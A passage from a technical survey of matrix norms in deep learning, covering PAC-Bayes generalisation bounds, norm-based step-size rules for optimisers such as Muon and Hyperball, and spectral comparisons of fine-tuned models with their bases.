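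2. **Equalise the layers.** Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network so that they all have the same spectral norm β, without changing the product of the norms, leaves the outputs unchanged.
3. **Choose the noise scale.** Let the network have d layers of width at most h, and inputs of length at most B. With probability at least 1/2, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has spectral norm at most σ√(2h ln(4dh)) in every layer. Substituting this into Lemma 2 and requiring a shift below γ/4 gives σ = γ/(42dBβᵈ⁻¹√(h ln(4dh))).
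4. **Compute KL.** The prior is Gaussian with mean zero and the same σ, so KL is (‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖W_d‖_F²)/(2σ²).
5. **Remove the dependence on the trained weights.** The prior must not depend on training, but σ depends on β. The proof therefore fixes a grid of possible values for β in advance and uses one close to the true value. Allowing for every value on the grid adds only a logarithmic term.

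The final theorem bounds the true error by the share of training examples with margin at most γ, plus a term of order

√([B²d²h ln(dh) · ‖W₁‖₂²⋯‖W_d‖₂² · S + ln(dN/δ)]/(γ²N))

where S is the sum of the layers' stable ranks. Large margins and low stable ranks make the bound smaller, but the product of spectral norms appears again.

The theorem does not imply that every network that generalises well must tolerate noise. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some of these networks are not fault tolerant.

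### Why the bounds are often vacuous

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information and is called vacuous. Suppose the layers in the four-layer example have width 1,000 and stable rank 10, and every training example has a margin above 1. With the constants from the proof, KL is about 1.4 × 10¹¹, and the bound falls below 1 only with more than 2.2 trillion training examples.

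The requirement is this large partly because the constants are loose. Using the tighter bound on Gaussian noise, and the recursion instead of Lemma 2, reduces it to about 9 billion examples (ignoring the small increase from the grid), which is still far more than the 60,000 in MNIST.

Even a simple bound based on the number of parameters can be tighter than the one from Neyshabur and colleagues. They compare the two in the case most favourable to their own bound, where the product of norms is no larger than the margin allows, and theirs is tighter only if the stable rank of each layer is well below h/d.

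*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) reports that spectral norms in practice can be as large as 2 or 3, so the product of norms grows rapidly with depth. The first step of the proof loosens the bound further because it requires a single draw of noise to be harmless for every allowed input at once, including inputs that never occur.

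Tighter algebra may not always give a useful guarantee. Some bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to true error for a whole set of possible networks at once. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* shows that in some settings with more parameters than training examples, every such bound is vacuous.

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds by numerically optimising the noise for a particular network. But those bounds apply to a classifier with random weights, not to the original network.

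### Measuring noise resilience on the training data

Nagarajan and Kolter replace the product of norms with quantities measured on the training data. Their theorem requires limits on the lengths of the activations and on the norms of the Jacobians between layers. It also requires every ReLU's input to be far enough from zero that the noise cannot switch the unit on or off. The proof shows layer by layer that these conditions also hold for most new inputs. The noise then only has to be harmless with high probability for each input separately, not for all inputs at once.

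On MNIST networks of width 40, most terms in the new bound were between 1 and 100 and grew by a factor of about 1.57 per layer. The product-of-norms term grew by a factor of 2.15 per layer and reached values between 1,000 and 100,000.

The requirement on ReLU inputs cancels most of this gain. The bound grows as the smallest absolute ReLU input shrinks, and in practice a few of these inputs are almost zero. For shallower networks, the complete bound was therefore orders of magnitude larger than earlier bounds, and it became smaller than them only at a depth of 28. Growing by a factor of 1.57 per layer increases the bound about 300,000-fold over 28 layers, and offsetting that growth alone would take roughly 90 billion training examples.

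To see how much these few inputs matter, Nagarajan and Kolter left out the 5% of training examples with the smallest values. The troublesome term fell by orders of magnitude, to about 10,000. When they instead left out half of the units in each layer, it fell to about 100. Neither figure gives a valid bound, but both suggest that a proof allowing a few units to switch could give a much tighter bound.

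### Giving sensitive directions less noise

Another remedy changes the shape of the noise. The original proof adds equal noise to every weight, so the most sensitive directions limit the noise everywhere. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, describe the sensitivity of the network with a matrix A. If u is the list of all the weight changes, A must satisfy

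largest change in any score ≤ ‖Au‖

The noise has covariance σ²R, and minimising an upper bound on KL gives

R = (I + cAᵀA)⁻¹

where c grows with the squared length of the weight vector and shrinks with the squared margin. Directions in which A is large receive less noise.

The choice of A determines the bound. All three versions in the table contain the squared product of spectral norms and the sum of stable ranks, so this framework does not remove the dependence on norm products. The table gives the factor that multiplies these two quantities, where k is the number of classes.

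| Noise model | Factor | Value for d = 4, h = 1,000, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal noise (Neyshabur and colleagues) | d²h ln(dh) | about 133,000 |
| Diagonal A | d²h² | 16 million |
| Low-rank A | d²k | 160 |

The diagonal version is looser than the original for wide networks. The low-rank version is much tighter because, to first order, only k directions in each layer's weights can affect k scores at a given input. In the four-layer example, it reduces the required number of training examples from 2.2 trillion to about 630 million. For convolutional networks, Yi and colleagues obtain similar factors and replace the norms of the weight matrices with norms of the much smaller filters.

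The low-rank result is less well supported than the diagonal one, which uses Lemma 2. The low-rank proof replaces the output shift with a first-order Taylor expansion and drops the remainder, although the noise has a finite size and can switch ReLU units on or off. It also takes the k directions from the Jacobian at one input, but the theorem requires a single noise distribution that works for all inputs, and their Jacobians generally differ. The proof for convolutional networks with wrap-around filters makes the same first-order approximation and also treats ReLU as if it acted separately on each frequency. Until someone bounds these errors, the factor of d²k is an estimate of what a sensitivity-based bound might achieve.

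## Choosing the size of a training step

The learning rate sets how far the weights move in one training step, but the change in the outputs is usually what matters. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) points out that without its running averages, Adam moves every weight up or down by exactly the learning rate η. As the background section showed, the spectral norm of such an update to a 4,096 × 4,096 layer can vary 64-fold depending on the signs, so the worst-case output shift can vary by the same factor at the same learning rate.

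With plain gradient descent, the effect of a learning rate also depends on how the weights are scaled. Doubling one ReLU layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the outputs unchanged, but it halves the first layer's gradient and doubles the second's. At the same learning rate, the size of the update relative to the weights falls to a quarter in the first layer and rises fourfold in the second.

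### Deep relative trust

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, proposed measuring a step by the relative change in each layer. For a network with L layers and no biases, let rₖ = ‖Eₖ‖_F/‖Wₖ‖_F. Their theorem states that

relative output shift ≤ (κ²β/α)ᴸ · [(1 + r₁)⋯(1 + r_L) − 1]

The bracket is the same as in the layer recursion, but with Frobenius norms in place of spectral norms. The factor in front comes from assuming that the nonlinearity scales the length of every vector, and the distance between any two vectors, by a factor between α and β, and that every W, E and W + E has a condition number of at most κ.

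The condition number lets us use Frobenius norms. In a square layer of width n, the assumption about E gives ‖E‖₂ ≤ κ‖E‖_F/√n, and the assumption about W gives ‖Wx‖ ≥ ‖W‖_F‖x‖/(κ√n). The layer's relative output shift is therefore at most κ²‖E‖_F/‖W‖_F.

Real networks rarely meet these assumptions. ReLU sends some nonzero vectors to zero, so α would have to be zero. If a gradient is computed from fewer examples than the layer has inputs, some of its singular values are zero, so its condition number is infinite. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a little noise in the updates would often fix this. Even with κ = 2 and α = β, the factor for 16 layers is 4.3 billion.

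They therefore drop the factor and assume that the bracket alone bounds the relative change in each layer's gradient, a modelling assumption called deep relative trust. A step along the negative gradient lowers the loss if the gradient changes by less than its own length during the step. Under deep relative trust, this condition holds for any relative step below 2^(1/L) − 1, which is 41% for two layers, 4.4% for 16 and 1.7% for 40.

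Bernstein and colleagues tested this by training fully connected networks with 2 and 16 layers on MNIST and freezing each at ten points in training. At each point, they moved every layer along its negative gradient by the same relative amount and recorded the loss and the change in the first layer's gradient. Both grew almost exponentially with the relative step size in the 16-layer network, and much more slowly in the 2-layer one. The bracket behaves similarly. For a relative step of 10%, it is 0.21 with 2 layers and 3.6 with 16. The experiment supports taking smaller relative steps in deeper networks, but it doesn't test the assumption about condition numbers.

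The Fromage optimiser gives each layer's weight matrix W a step whose Frobenius norm is η times that of W, then divides the new weights by √(1 + η²). The division matters in layers followed by normalisation, where the scale of W doesn't affect the loss. The gradient in these layers is perpendicular to W, so by Pythagoras' theorem each step multiplies the norm of W by √(1 + η²). Without the division, 100,000 steps at η = 1% would make the weights about 150 times larger.

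### The spectral condition

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) identifies the flaw in using Frobenius norms to set the step size. Weight matrices have a high stable rank and gradient updates have a low one, so their condition numbers are not similar. In a Gaussian layer of width 4,096, a rank-one update with 1% of the weight matrix's Frobenius norm has 32% of its spectral norm, compared with 16% at width 1,024. Steps with the same Frobenius norm relative to the weights can therefore shift the output more in wider networks.

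Their alternative starts from the activations. At any width, the entries of a layer's output should be of order 1, and training should be able to change them by an amount of order 1. A vector of m such entries has length of order √m. If the layer's n inputs are also of order 1, their length is of order √n, so W must be able to turn a length of √n into one of √m. The same reasoning applies to E, which gives the spectral condition:

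‖W‖₂ and ‖E‖₂ are both of order √(m/n)

This argument assumes that the outputs come close to the limits set by the spectral norms. At initialisation they do if the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, because a Gaussian W then multiplies the length of an independent input by at least about half of W's spectral norm. A gradient step on one example reaches the limit exactly for that example. Yang and colleagues measured updates from larger batches of CIFAR-10 images in small networks with hidden layers of width 300. Even for large batches, the updates had a stable rank below 10 and remained well aligned with the layer's inputs.

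The condition is stated only as "of order", which leaves the constant open. Because it determines how a step should scale with width, the constant can be tuned on a narrow model and reused on a wide one. For plain gradient descent, each layer's learning rate should be proportional to m/n. Yang and colleagues show that the condition recovers maximal update parametrisation (μP), a set of scaling rules previously derived from infinitely wide networks.

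A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has √(m/n) = 2. An input with an rms entry of 1 has length 64, so an update of spectral norm 0.02 shifts the output by at most 0.02 × 64 = 1.28. The rms shift across the 16,384 outputs is therefore at most 1.28/128 = 0.01. If W has spectral norm 2, the relative update size is 1%. For a layer with 16,384 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the same limit on the rms shift requires an update of spectral norm 0.005. Using 0.02 for both layers would allow an rms shift of up to 0.04 in the second layer, four times the limit for the first.

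### Steepest descent and Muon

Suppose the spectral norm of the step may be at most η. To first order, an update E changes the loss by the sum of the products of matching entries of E and the gradient G. If G = UΣVᵀ, this sum equals

σ₁u₁ᵀEv₁ + σ₂u₂ᵀEv₂ + …

Each uᵢᵀEvᵢ is at least −η, so the loss can fall by at most η(σ₁ + σ₂ + …). The update E = −ηUVᵀ achieves this maximum decrease. It keeps the gradient's singular vectors but gives them all the same singular value, η.

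If G = diag(10, 1, 0.1), this step lowers the loss by 11.1η to first order, while a plain gradient step with the same spectral norm lowers it by 10.1η. The advantage is larger when G has many small singular values. With one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, the reductions are 110η and 20η, respectively.

Bernstein and Newhouse connect this step to a bound on the loss. For a linear model with squared error and inputs of rms 1, the loss after an update E is at most the sum of the original loss, the first-order change and (n/2m)‖E‖₂². The last term is half the square of the largest possible rms output shift. Minimising the bound gives an update proportional to −UVᵀ. Deep networks have no bound this simple, so η still needs tuning.

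Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to a running average of recent gradients, M. Computing an SVD at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. A simple version divides M by its Frobenius norm to get X, then repeatedly replaces X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. Each round leaves the singular vectors unchanged and turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, which moves it closer to 1. A singular value of 0.1 reaches 0.97 after seven rounds. Practical versions use tuned coefficients so that they need fewer rounds.

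*Spectral Allocation* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Muon called Scion, which multiplies the result by √(m/n). Apart from the approximation error, a learning rate of 0.01 then limits the rms output shift to 0.01 for inputs of rms 1. In the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the shift is exactly 0.01 for every such input if M has full rank, because UVᵀ then preserves the length of every input. Another version, Moonlight, multiplies by 0.2√max(m, n). In this layer that factor is 25.6, while Scion's is 2, so learning rates are not interchangeable between versions of Muon.

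### The modular norm

Controlling each layer separately does not determine how to divide a limit on the whole network's output shift among the layers. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives each layer a sensitivity, which limits how much the layer stretches a change in its input, and a mass, which sets the layer's share of the total change.

Take two layers in sequence with masses M₁ and M₂. Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest rms shifts that their updates can cause in their own outputs, and let s₂ be the second layer's sensitivity. The modular norm of the combined update is the larger of

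s₂e₁(M₁ + M₂)/M₁ and e₂(M₁ + M₂)/M₂

To first order, the final output shifts by at most s₂e₁ + e₂. If the modular norm is η, the first term is at most ηM₁/(M₁ + M₂) and the second at most ηM₂/(M₁ + M₂), so the total is at most η. If the masses are equal, s₂ = 1.5 and η = 0.01, the first layer may shift its output by at most 0.0033 and the second by at most 0.005. We can extend the norm to a whole network by treating the pair as a single module and repeating the calculation. Similar rules apply to parallel branches.

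Large and colleagues tested the method on small GPT models trained for 10,000 steps. When they normalised Adam's updates in the modular norm, the best learning rate stayed roughly the same as they increased the width or the number of transformer blocks. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) reports preliminary signs of a similar result for optimisers that limit the norms of the weights, also on small language models.

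### Constraining the weights

Limiting each step doesn't limit the total change. In the example layer, 100 aligned steps of spectral norm 0.02 could double the spectral norm of W from 2 to 4. The layer would then stretch input changes twice as much, and a modular norm computed with the old sensitivity would no longer bound the output shift. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, indirectly limits this growth. A more direct method is to fix a norm of W at a value R, which keeps the weights on a surface, or manifold. If that norm is the spectral norm, the spectral norm of the total update cannot exceed 2R.

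*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hyperball, which fixes the Frobenius norm of the weights. It rescales another optimiser's step to length ηR, applies it, then rescales the weights to length R. A version using the spectral norm would directly control the most a matrix can stretch a vector, but computing that norm exactly generally requires an SVD.

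Wen and colleagues trained language models with 1.2 billion parameters and compared how many training tokens each optimiser needed to reach the same loss. Muon with weight decay was about 10% more efficient than AdamW (Adam with weight decay), and Muon with Hyperball (MuonH) was 20–30% more efficient than AdamW. Across models of different depths and widths, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 for MuonH and 2 to 4 for the optimisers with weight decay.

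Other results are less decisive. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with MuonH reached a loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW, but Wen and colleagues chose the settings for both runs by hand. On a public benchmark based on a small GPT model, MuonH and tuned Muon with weight decay both took 3,325 steps to reach almost the same loss.

An and colleagues tested constraints on both norms. Their optimiser, MACRO, first removes the part of the momentum that would change the constrained norm. It then orthogonalises the rest as Muon does, takes a step proportional to R, and rescales the weights. They trained Qwen3-style models on 40 tokens per parameter, with five random seeds. The table gives validation perplexity (lower is better).

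| Optimiser | Fixed norm | 240M parameters | 600M parameters | 1.2B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | none | 20.72 | 15.37 | 12.99 |
| MuonH | Frobenius | 20.55 | 15.23 | 12.92 |
| MuonH | spectral | 20.63 | 15.33 | 12.88 |
| MACRO | Frobenius | 20.58 | 15.29 | 12.85 |
| MACRO | spectral | 20.50 | 15.30 | 12.90 |

The best constrained optimiser improved on Muon's perplexity by about 1% at each size. Differences between seeds were much smaller, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. No norm was consistently best. In An and colleagues' results, the spectral version of MACRO did better than the Frobenius version at 240 million parameters, although they write that the Frobenius version was better at all three sizes. A 1% gain in perplexity is only about 0.01 in loss. This doesn't contradict the larger token savings in the Hyperball study, because loss falls slowly late in training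 and a small improvement can take many tokens.

Constraints made a much larger difference when An and colleagues stored the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with low precision. The change raised Muon's final loss by 1.15 in the 240-million-parameter model and 0.94 in the 600-million-parameter one. For MACRO, the increases were between 0.02 and 0.05. Rounding in this format can erase a change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. With Muon, the norm of one matrix grew until a typical step was only about 0.25% of it, so rounding could discard much of the training. A relative step can therefore be too small as well as too large. (Rounding a finished model is a separate problem, which the section on quantisation covers.)

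### What the output bound explains

The output bound explains why layers of different shapes need different steps, and why a learning rate tuned on a small model can work on a larger one. It can also help explain training stability. An and colleagues removed most of the normalisation layers with learned gains from a 330-million-parameter model. Muon then diverged at the highest learning rate they tried, while both the spectral and Frobenius versions of MACRO remained stable. At its best learning rate, the spectral version reached a loss of 2.739, compared with 2.758 for the Frobenius version and 2.813 for Muon.

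With the usual normalisation, the size of the weights mattered much less. Increasing R fivefold allows outputs five times as large, but changed the 600-million-parameter model's perplexity by less than 0.3%. Normalisation cancels most of the change in scale, and MACRO's steps grow in proportion to R, so the relative update size stays the same. The gains in standard models therefore can't come mainly from limiting the absolute size of the outputs.

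One alternative explanation is that constraints change the learning-rate schedule. If the scale of W does not affect the loss, only the angle between the old and new weights matters, with each matrix treated as one long vector. For a step E perpendicular to W, this angle is approximately ‖E‖_F/‖W‖_F. In *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that at a constant learning rate, the angle per unit of update shrinks during ordinary Muon training because the weights grow. With MuonH it stays almost constant, which could explain why MuonH starts more slowly but overtakes Muon later.

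To test this, they adjusted one optimiser's learning rate at every step to match the other's effective rate. This reproduced at least part of the difference in training behaviour, and they conclude that the difference comes mainly from the effective step size, not from a better direction. Wen and colleagues also use this angle to explain Hyperball, so the two groups disagree less about the mechanism than about whether Hyperball removes the need for careful scheduling. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a language model trained with MuonH, based its learning-rate schedule on a similar analysis.

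The schedule doesn't explain why Muon's direction works better than a plain gradient step. Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage to curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes along a direction. At several points in training, they split Muon's momentum matrices into singular directions and measured the best step along each one, using data that had not contributed to the latest gradient. The best step was small in the strongest direction and several times larger in most of the others. Plain gradient descent takes its largest step in the strongest direction, while Muon takes equal steps in all of them, which is closer to the measured optimum.

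SAMuon, a modified version of Muon, keeps Muon's usual step in the strongest direction and takes larger steps in the rest. In models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, it needed 13% to 24% fewer tokens than Muon to reach the same loss. At the same learning rate, its steps have a larger spectral norm than Muon's and so allow a larger worst-case output shift. A spectral limit is the same for all directions, so it doesn't show which directions can safely take larger steps.

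Muon's advantage may also depend on the stage of training. *Muonᵖ* (2026) reports that Muon did worse than both AdamW and Muonᵖ when fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Muonᵖ is a variant of Muon that raises the singular values to a fractional power instead of making them all equal. The Llama model had been pre-trained with AdamW, but Muon also did worse on a model pre-trained with Muon, so a mismatch between optimisers doesn't fully explain the result. The output bound holds equally in pre-training and fine-tuning, so it can't explain the reversal either. One possible reason is that equalising the singular values strengthens weak directions in the gradient, which may disturb what a trained model already does well.

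## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Fine-tuning changes a layer's weights over thousands of training steps, but the released checkpoints let us compute only the total change, E. The norms and singular values of E show how large the change is and how many directions it uses. Comparing the singular values and vectors of the base weights W with those of W + E shows how much the layer itself has changed. These numbers are easy to misread on their own, so a sound comparison takes six steps.

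1. Confirm that the fine-tuned model descends from the supposed base.
2. Check the precision in which each checkpoint stores its weights.
3. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones to get E for each weight matrix.
4. Compute the spectral norm, Frobenius norm and stable rank of E.
5. Measure how far the singular values of W have moved, and the principal angles between the old and new top-k subspaces.
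6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a random matrix of the same shape and Frobenius norm in place of E.

### Confirming the ancestor

The simplest test is to flatten each model's weights into one long vector and compute the cosine between the two vectors. If the fine-tuning update is perpendicular to the base weights and has 10% of their Frobenius norm, the cosine is 1/√1.01 ≈ 0.995. For unrelated models, it should be close to zero.

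Altaf (2026) applied this test to 13 pairs of released models in a single-author preprint, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. The cosine was at least 0.99 for all seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. It was between 0.20 and 0.60 for three models specialised in code or mathematics, which had trained on far more data. The supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its base model. Its real parent was a checkpoint on a separate branch, with which it had a cosine of 0.995.

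The other measurements would not have revealed this mistake. The difference between the two unrelated OLMo models had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than a random matrix's, almost the same as for the real fine-tuning update. The size of the difference is not a reliable test either, because two unrelated matrices with equal Frobenius norms differ by about 141% of that norm, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B differs from its own base by 156%.

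### False sparsity from rounding

Most released checkpoints store weights in bfloat16 (bf16), where rounding can erase small training steps. With Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight near 0.02 needs about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. If the weight moves less than that, its entry in E is exactly zero even though training changed it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured how many stored weights stayed unchanged after two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that pass a program's check, left 36% to 92% unchanged.

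One test counts a weight as unchanged if its values in the base and fine-tuned models differ by at most 0.1% of the larger value. For bf16 numbers, this means the two values are identical. An earlier study used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, which counts 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal even though the second is twice the first.

The weights that show zero change may still have had nonzero gradients. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite a study in which storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity without improving performance.

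High sparsity also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Altaf kept the weights in bf16 during a first round of ordinary fine-tuning runs, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. With 32-bit weights, at most 0.001% stayed the same.

Rounding also adds noise to the nonzero entries of E. The rounding error in one bf16 weight is typically 0.11% to 0.23% of its value. If the errors in the two checkpoints are independent, their combined error is 0.16% to 0.32% of the weight's value. This is a serious problem for the last two training stages of OLMo 2 1B, which used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then reinforcement learning. Their updates are only 0.4% and 0.3% of the size of the weights, and 39% and 52% of the entries in the stored differences are exactly zero.

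Weyl's theorem gives a way to check how much of such an update is real rather than rounding error. If R is the combined rounding error and k singular values of the stored difference exceed ‖R‖₂, the true update has rank at least k. Altaf simulated R and found that only 13% of the singular values exceeded ‖R‖₂ for the DPO stage and 3% for the reinforcement learning stage, compared with 91% to 100% in most of the other released pairs.

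### Measuring the update against noise

Even when rounding is negligible, the number of directions E uses depends on the measure. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples and compared E with the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives averages over the attention and MLP matrices, as a share of the largest possible rank.

| Measure | Fine-tuning update | Random difference | Pre-trained W |
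|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values of at least 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| Effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 84.6% |
| Directions that hold 90% of the squared Frobenius norm | 54.1% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The effective rank of a matrix is exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. It equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

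The update looks almost as spread out as noise by a count of its singular values, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both results hold because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. For example, suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1. All 100 exceed 1% of the largest, and the effective rank is 88, but the stable rank is only 1.99.

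The random matrix must have the same shape as E. For an m × n Gaussian matrix, the stable rank is about mn/(√m + √n)². This is 25% of the largest possible rank for a square matrix but 49% for a 4,864 × 896 matrix.

A stable rank below that of noise is also only weak evidence that an update is special, since the pre-trained weights and the difference between the two unrelated OLMo models have stable ranks below that of noise too.

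### Controls for what the model learned

A low stable rank would be a mark of instruction tuning only if training on other data produced a different stable rank. Altaf trained the same Qwen model on Wikipedia articles and on Python code, with the same number of tokens. The stable ranks were 9.3% and 9.4%, compared with 9.7% for the instruction data. In a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the type of data made a clearer difference, but the stable rank of the instruction update fell between the other two.

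Another control used the Wikipedia articles with their words in random order, which leaves little to learn beyond word frequencies. It produced the most concentrated updates, with stable ranks of 4.2% in Qwen and 0.9% in SmolLM2. In SmolLM2, one direction accounted for 21% of the squared Frobenius norm. Altaf tested whether this was because the update mainly makes common words more likely, but other updates also tended to do this.

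For preference training, the control swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which removes any overall preference. The model trained on real preferences chose the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs, and the control did so in 51%. Yet the two updates had stable ranks of 5.3% and 5.5% and the same Frobenius norm.

Their main directions were also similar. The mean squared cosine of the principal angles between their top-16 left singular subspaces was 0.27, compared with 0.28 for two DPO runs on real preferences with different random seeds and about 0.04 expected for random subspaces. Very little of the update's shape or main directions therefore came from the preferences. This experiment used one small model that had learned only a modest preference, so a stronger preference might have a clearer effect on the update.

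### The same norms with opposite effects

Some studies compare a property of W before and after training instead of examining E. A 2025 paper introducing the Timber editing method found that post-training barely changed the effective rank of W, and cited this as evidence that post-training is superficial.

Altaf tested the inference by adding random updates to Qwen3-0.6B. In each matrix, the random update had the same Frobenius norm as the real one. Overall, the real update was 12.7% of the size of the weights.

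| Model | Change in effective rank of W | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 59.5% |
| Base + Gaussian update | 0.50% | 4.1% |
| Base + random directions with the real update's singular values | 0.48% | 5.8% |
| Base + real update (the released instruct model) | 0.13% | 64.5% |

Effective rank can therefore stay almost unchanged whether the weight changes produce a working assistant or a ruined model. The instruct model answered in its own chat format, so its small lead over the base does not measure improvement exactly, but the other two models collapsed far too much for the format to explain.

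The random update in the third row has the same spectral norm, Frobenius norm and stable rank as the real one, so any bound that uses only the singular values of E gives the same result for both. The two updates differ in how their singular vectors line up with W and with the layer's inputs.

A test of whether a model still works also has to suit that model. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 18.1 for the base model, 33.1 after either kind of random update, and 50.1 for the instruct model. Judged by perplexity alone, the instruct model would look the most damaged, even though it works as an assistant.

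Timber shrinks the weakest directions of E, those beyond its effective rank. In Qwen3-0.6B, these directions account for only 1.1% of the squared Frobenius norm, and shrinking them had no measurable effect on GSM8K accuracy. Scaling the whole update to about 75% of its size instead raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Altaf scaled the whole update down further, and accuracy appeared to fall by 3.1 points. Timber's paper reports that the method raised GPQA-Diamond accuracy by 5.1 points. Altaf measured a gain of less than one point from Timber, with a different evaluation set-up and an uncertainty of about three points.

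### From a KL limit to a weight bound

Zhu and colleagues use the theorems of Weyl and Wedin to explain why reinforcement learning changes W so little. Their starting point is that common reinforcement learning algorithms keep each step from moving the model's output probabilities too far. Let K be the largest KL divergence that a step may cause, and let Δ be the list of all the weight changes in that step. For a small step,

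KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the weights. Suppose F has curvature of at least μ in every direction the update uses, so that ΔᵀFΔ ≥ μ‖Δ‖². Then, apart from a correction that vanishes for small K, the update to any one weight matrix satisfies

‖E‖₂ ≤ ‖E‖_F ≤ √(2K/μ)

Weyl's theorem shows that no singular value of W can change by more than this amount. The same amount divided by the singular value gap bounds how far the top-k singular subspaces can rotate.

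The paper's rotation bound, ‖E‖₂/(σₖ − σₖ₊₁), can fail because it uses only the gap in W. In the earlier example where an update swaps the two eigenvectors of diag(3, 1), the sine of the angle is 1, but the formula gives 0.51. Subtracting ‖E‖₂ from the gap fixes the bound, and the correction hardly matters for very small updates.

A more serious limitation is that the argument covers only one step. In a run of 1,200 updates, the total change could reach 1,200 times the per-step limit if every step pointed the same way. In one of the paper's runs, the KL divergence from the starting model rose steadily during training.

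The result also depends heavily on the curvature floor μ. With K = 0.0005 and μ = 0.1, the norm of E is at most 0.1. Lowering μ to 0.001 raises the limit to 1, and if μ is zero there is no limit. Zhu and colleagues did not measure the curvature, which would take too much computation in models this large. They propose that the updates tend to lie in directions of low curvature, where the bound is weakest.

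A limit on the size of E does not determine its direction. For example, the update c·u₁v₁ᵀ lies entirely along the top singular directions of W but meets the same limit as an update of norm c that avoids them. The argument also applies to supervised fine-tuning, since a small enough step causes a small KL divergence there too. The claim that reinforcement learning avoids the main directions of W therefore depends on measurements.

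### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in three sets of models. Qwen3-8B went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B went through more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, separate runs applied each method to the same base and reached similar scores in mathematics.

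In all three, reinforcement learning left the singular values almost unchanged and rotated the top-k subspaces only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. Six models trained to act as agents and two trained on human preferences also had spectra close to those of their base models.

The Qwen3-14B comparison is the fairest because it has a common starting point, but equal scores do not imply updates of equal size. A smaller E would usually rotate W less, whatever the training method. The paper doesn't compare the measured angles with those from a random update of the same size, so how much of the difference comes from size alone remains unknown. (A large angle can also come from an intruder dimension, which is a reason to inspect the individual singular vectors.)

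For singular values, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, supply the missing comparison. The paper has the same first author as *The Path Not Taken*. Its main measure is the change in the singular values as a share of the whole update:

ρ = √((σ̃₁ − σ₁)² + (σ̃₂ − σ₂)² + …)/‖E‖_F

Mirsky's theorem guarantees that ρ is at most 1. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ρ averaged about 2% for reinforcement learning and 32% for the supervised fine-tuning that preceded it.

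A ρ of 2% is not strong evidence that reinforcement learning preserves the spectrum, because a small random update to a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix would give about 2.6%. To first order, only the diagonal entries uᵢᵀEvᵢ of UᵀEV change the singular values. They are one in 1,536 of the entries, so a random update has ρ ≈ 1/√1,536.

The paper's own calibration supports the same conclusion. It compares the share of the squared Frobenius norm of E that changes the spectrum with the share expected from a random update. For reinforcement learning, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.35, depending on the type of matrix, so the updates showed no strong tendency to preserve the spectrum. For supervised fine-tuning, the ratio was between 89 and 1,364.

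This means supervised fine-tuning is now the step that needs explaining, because it reduced the singular values substantially in this model. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor gives ρ = 1, so weight decay could be part of the cause, although the paper does not test this.

### Restoring the base spectrum

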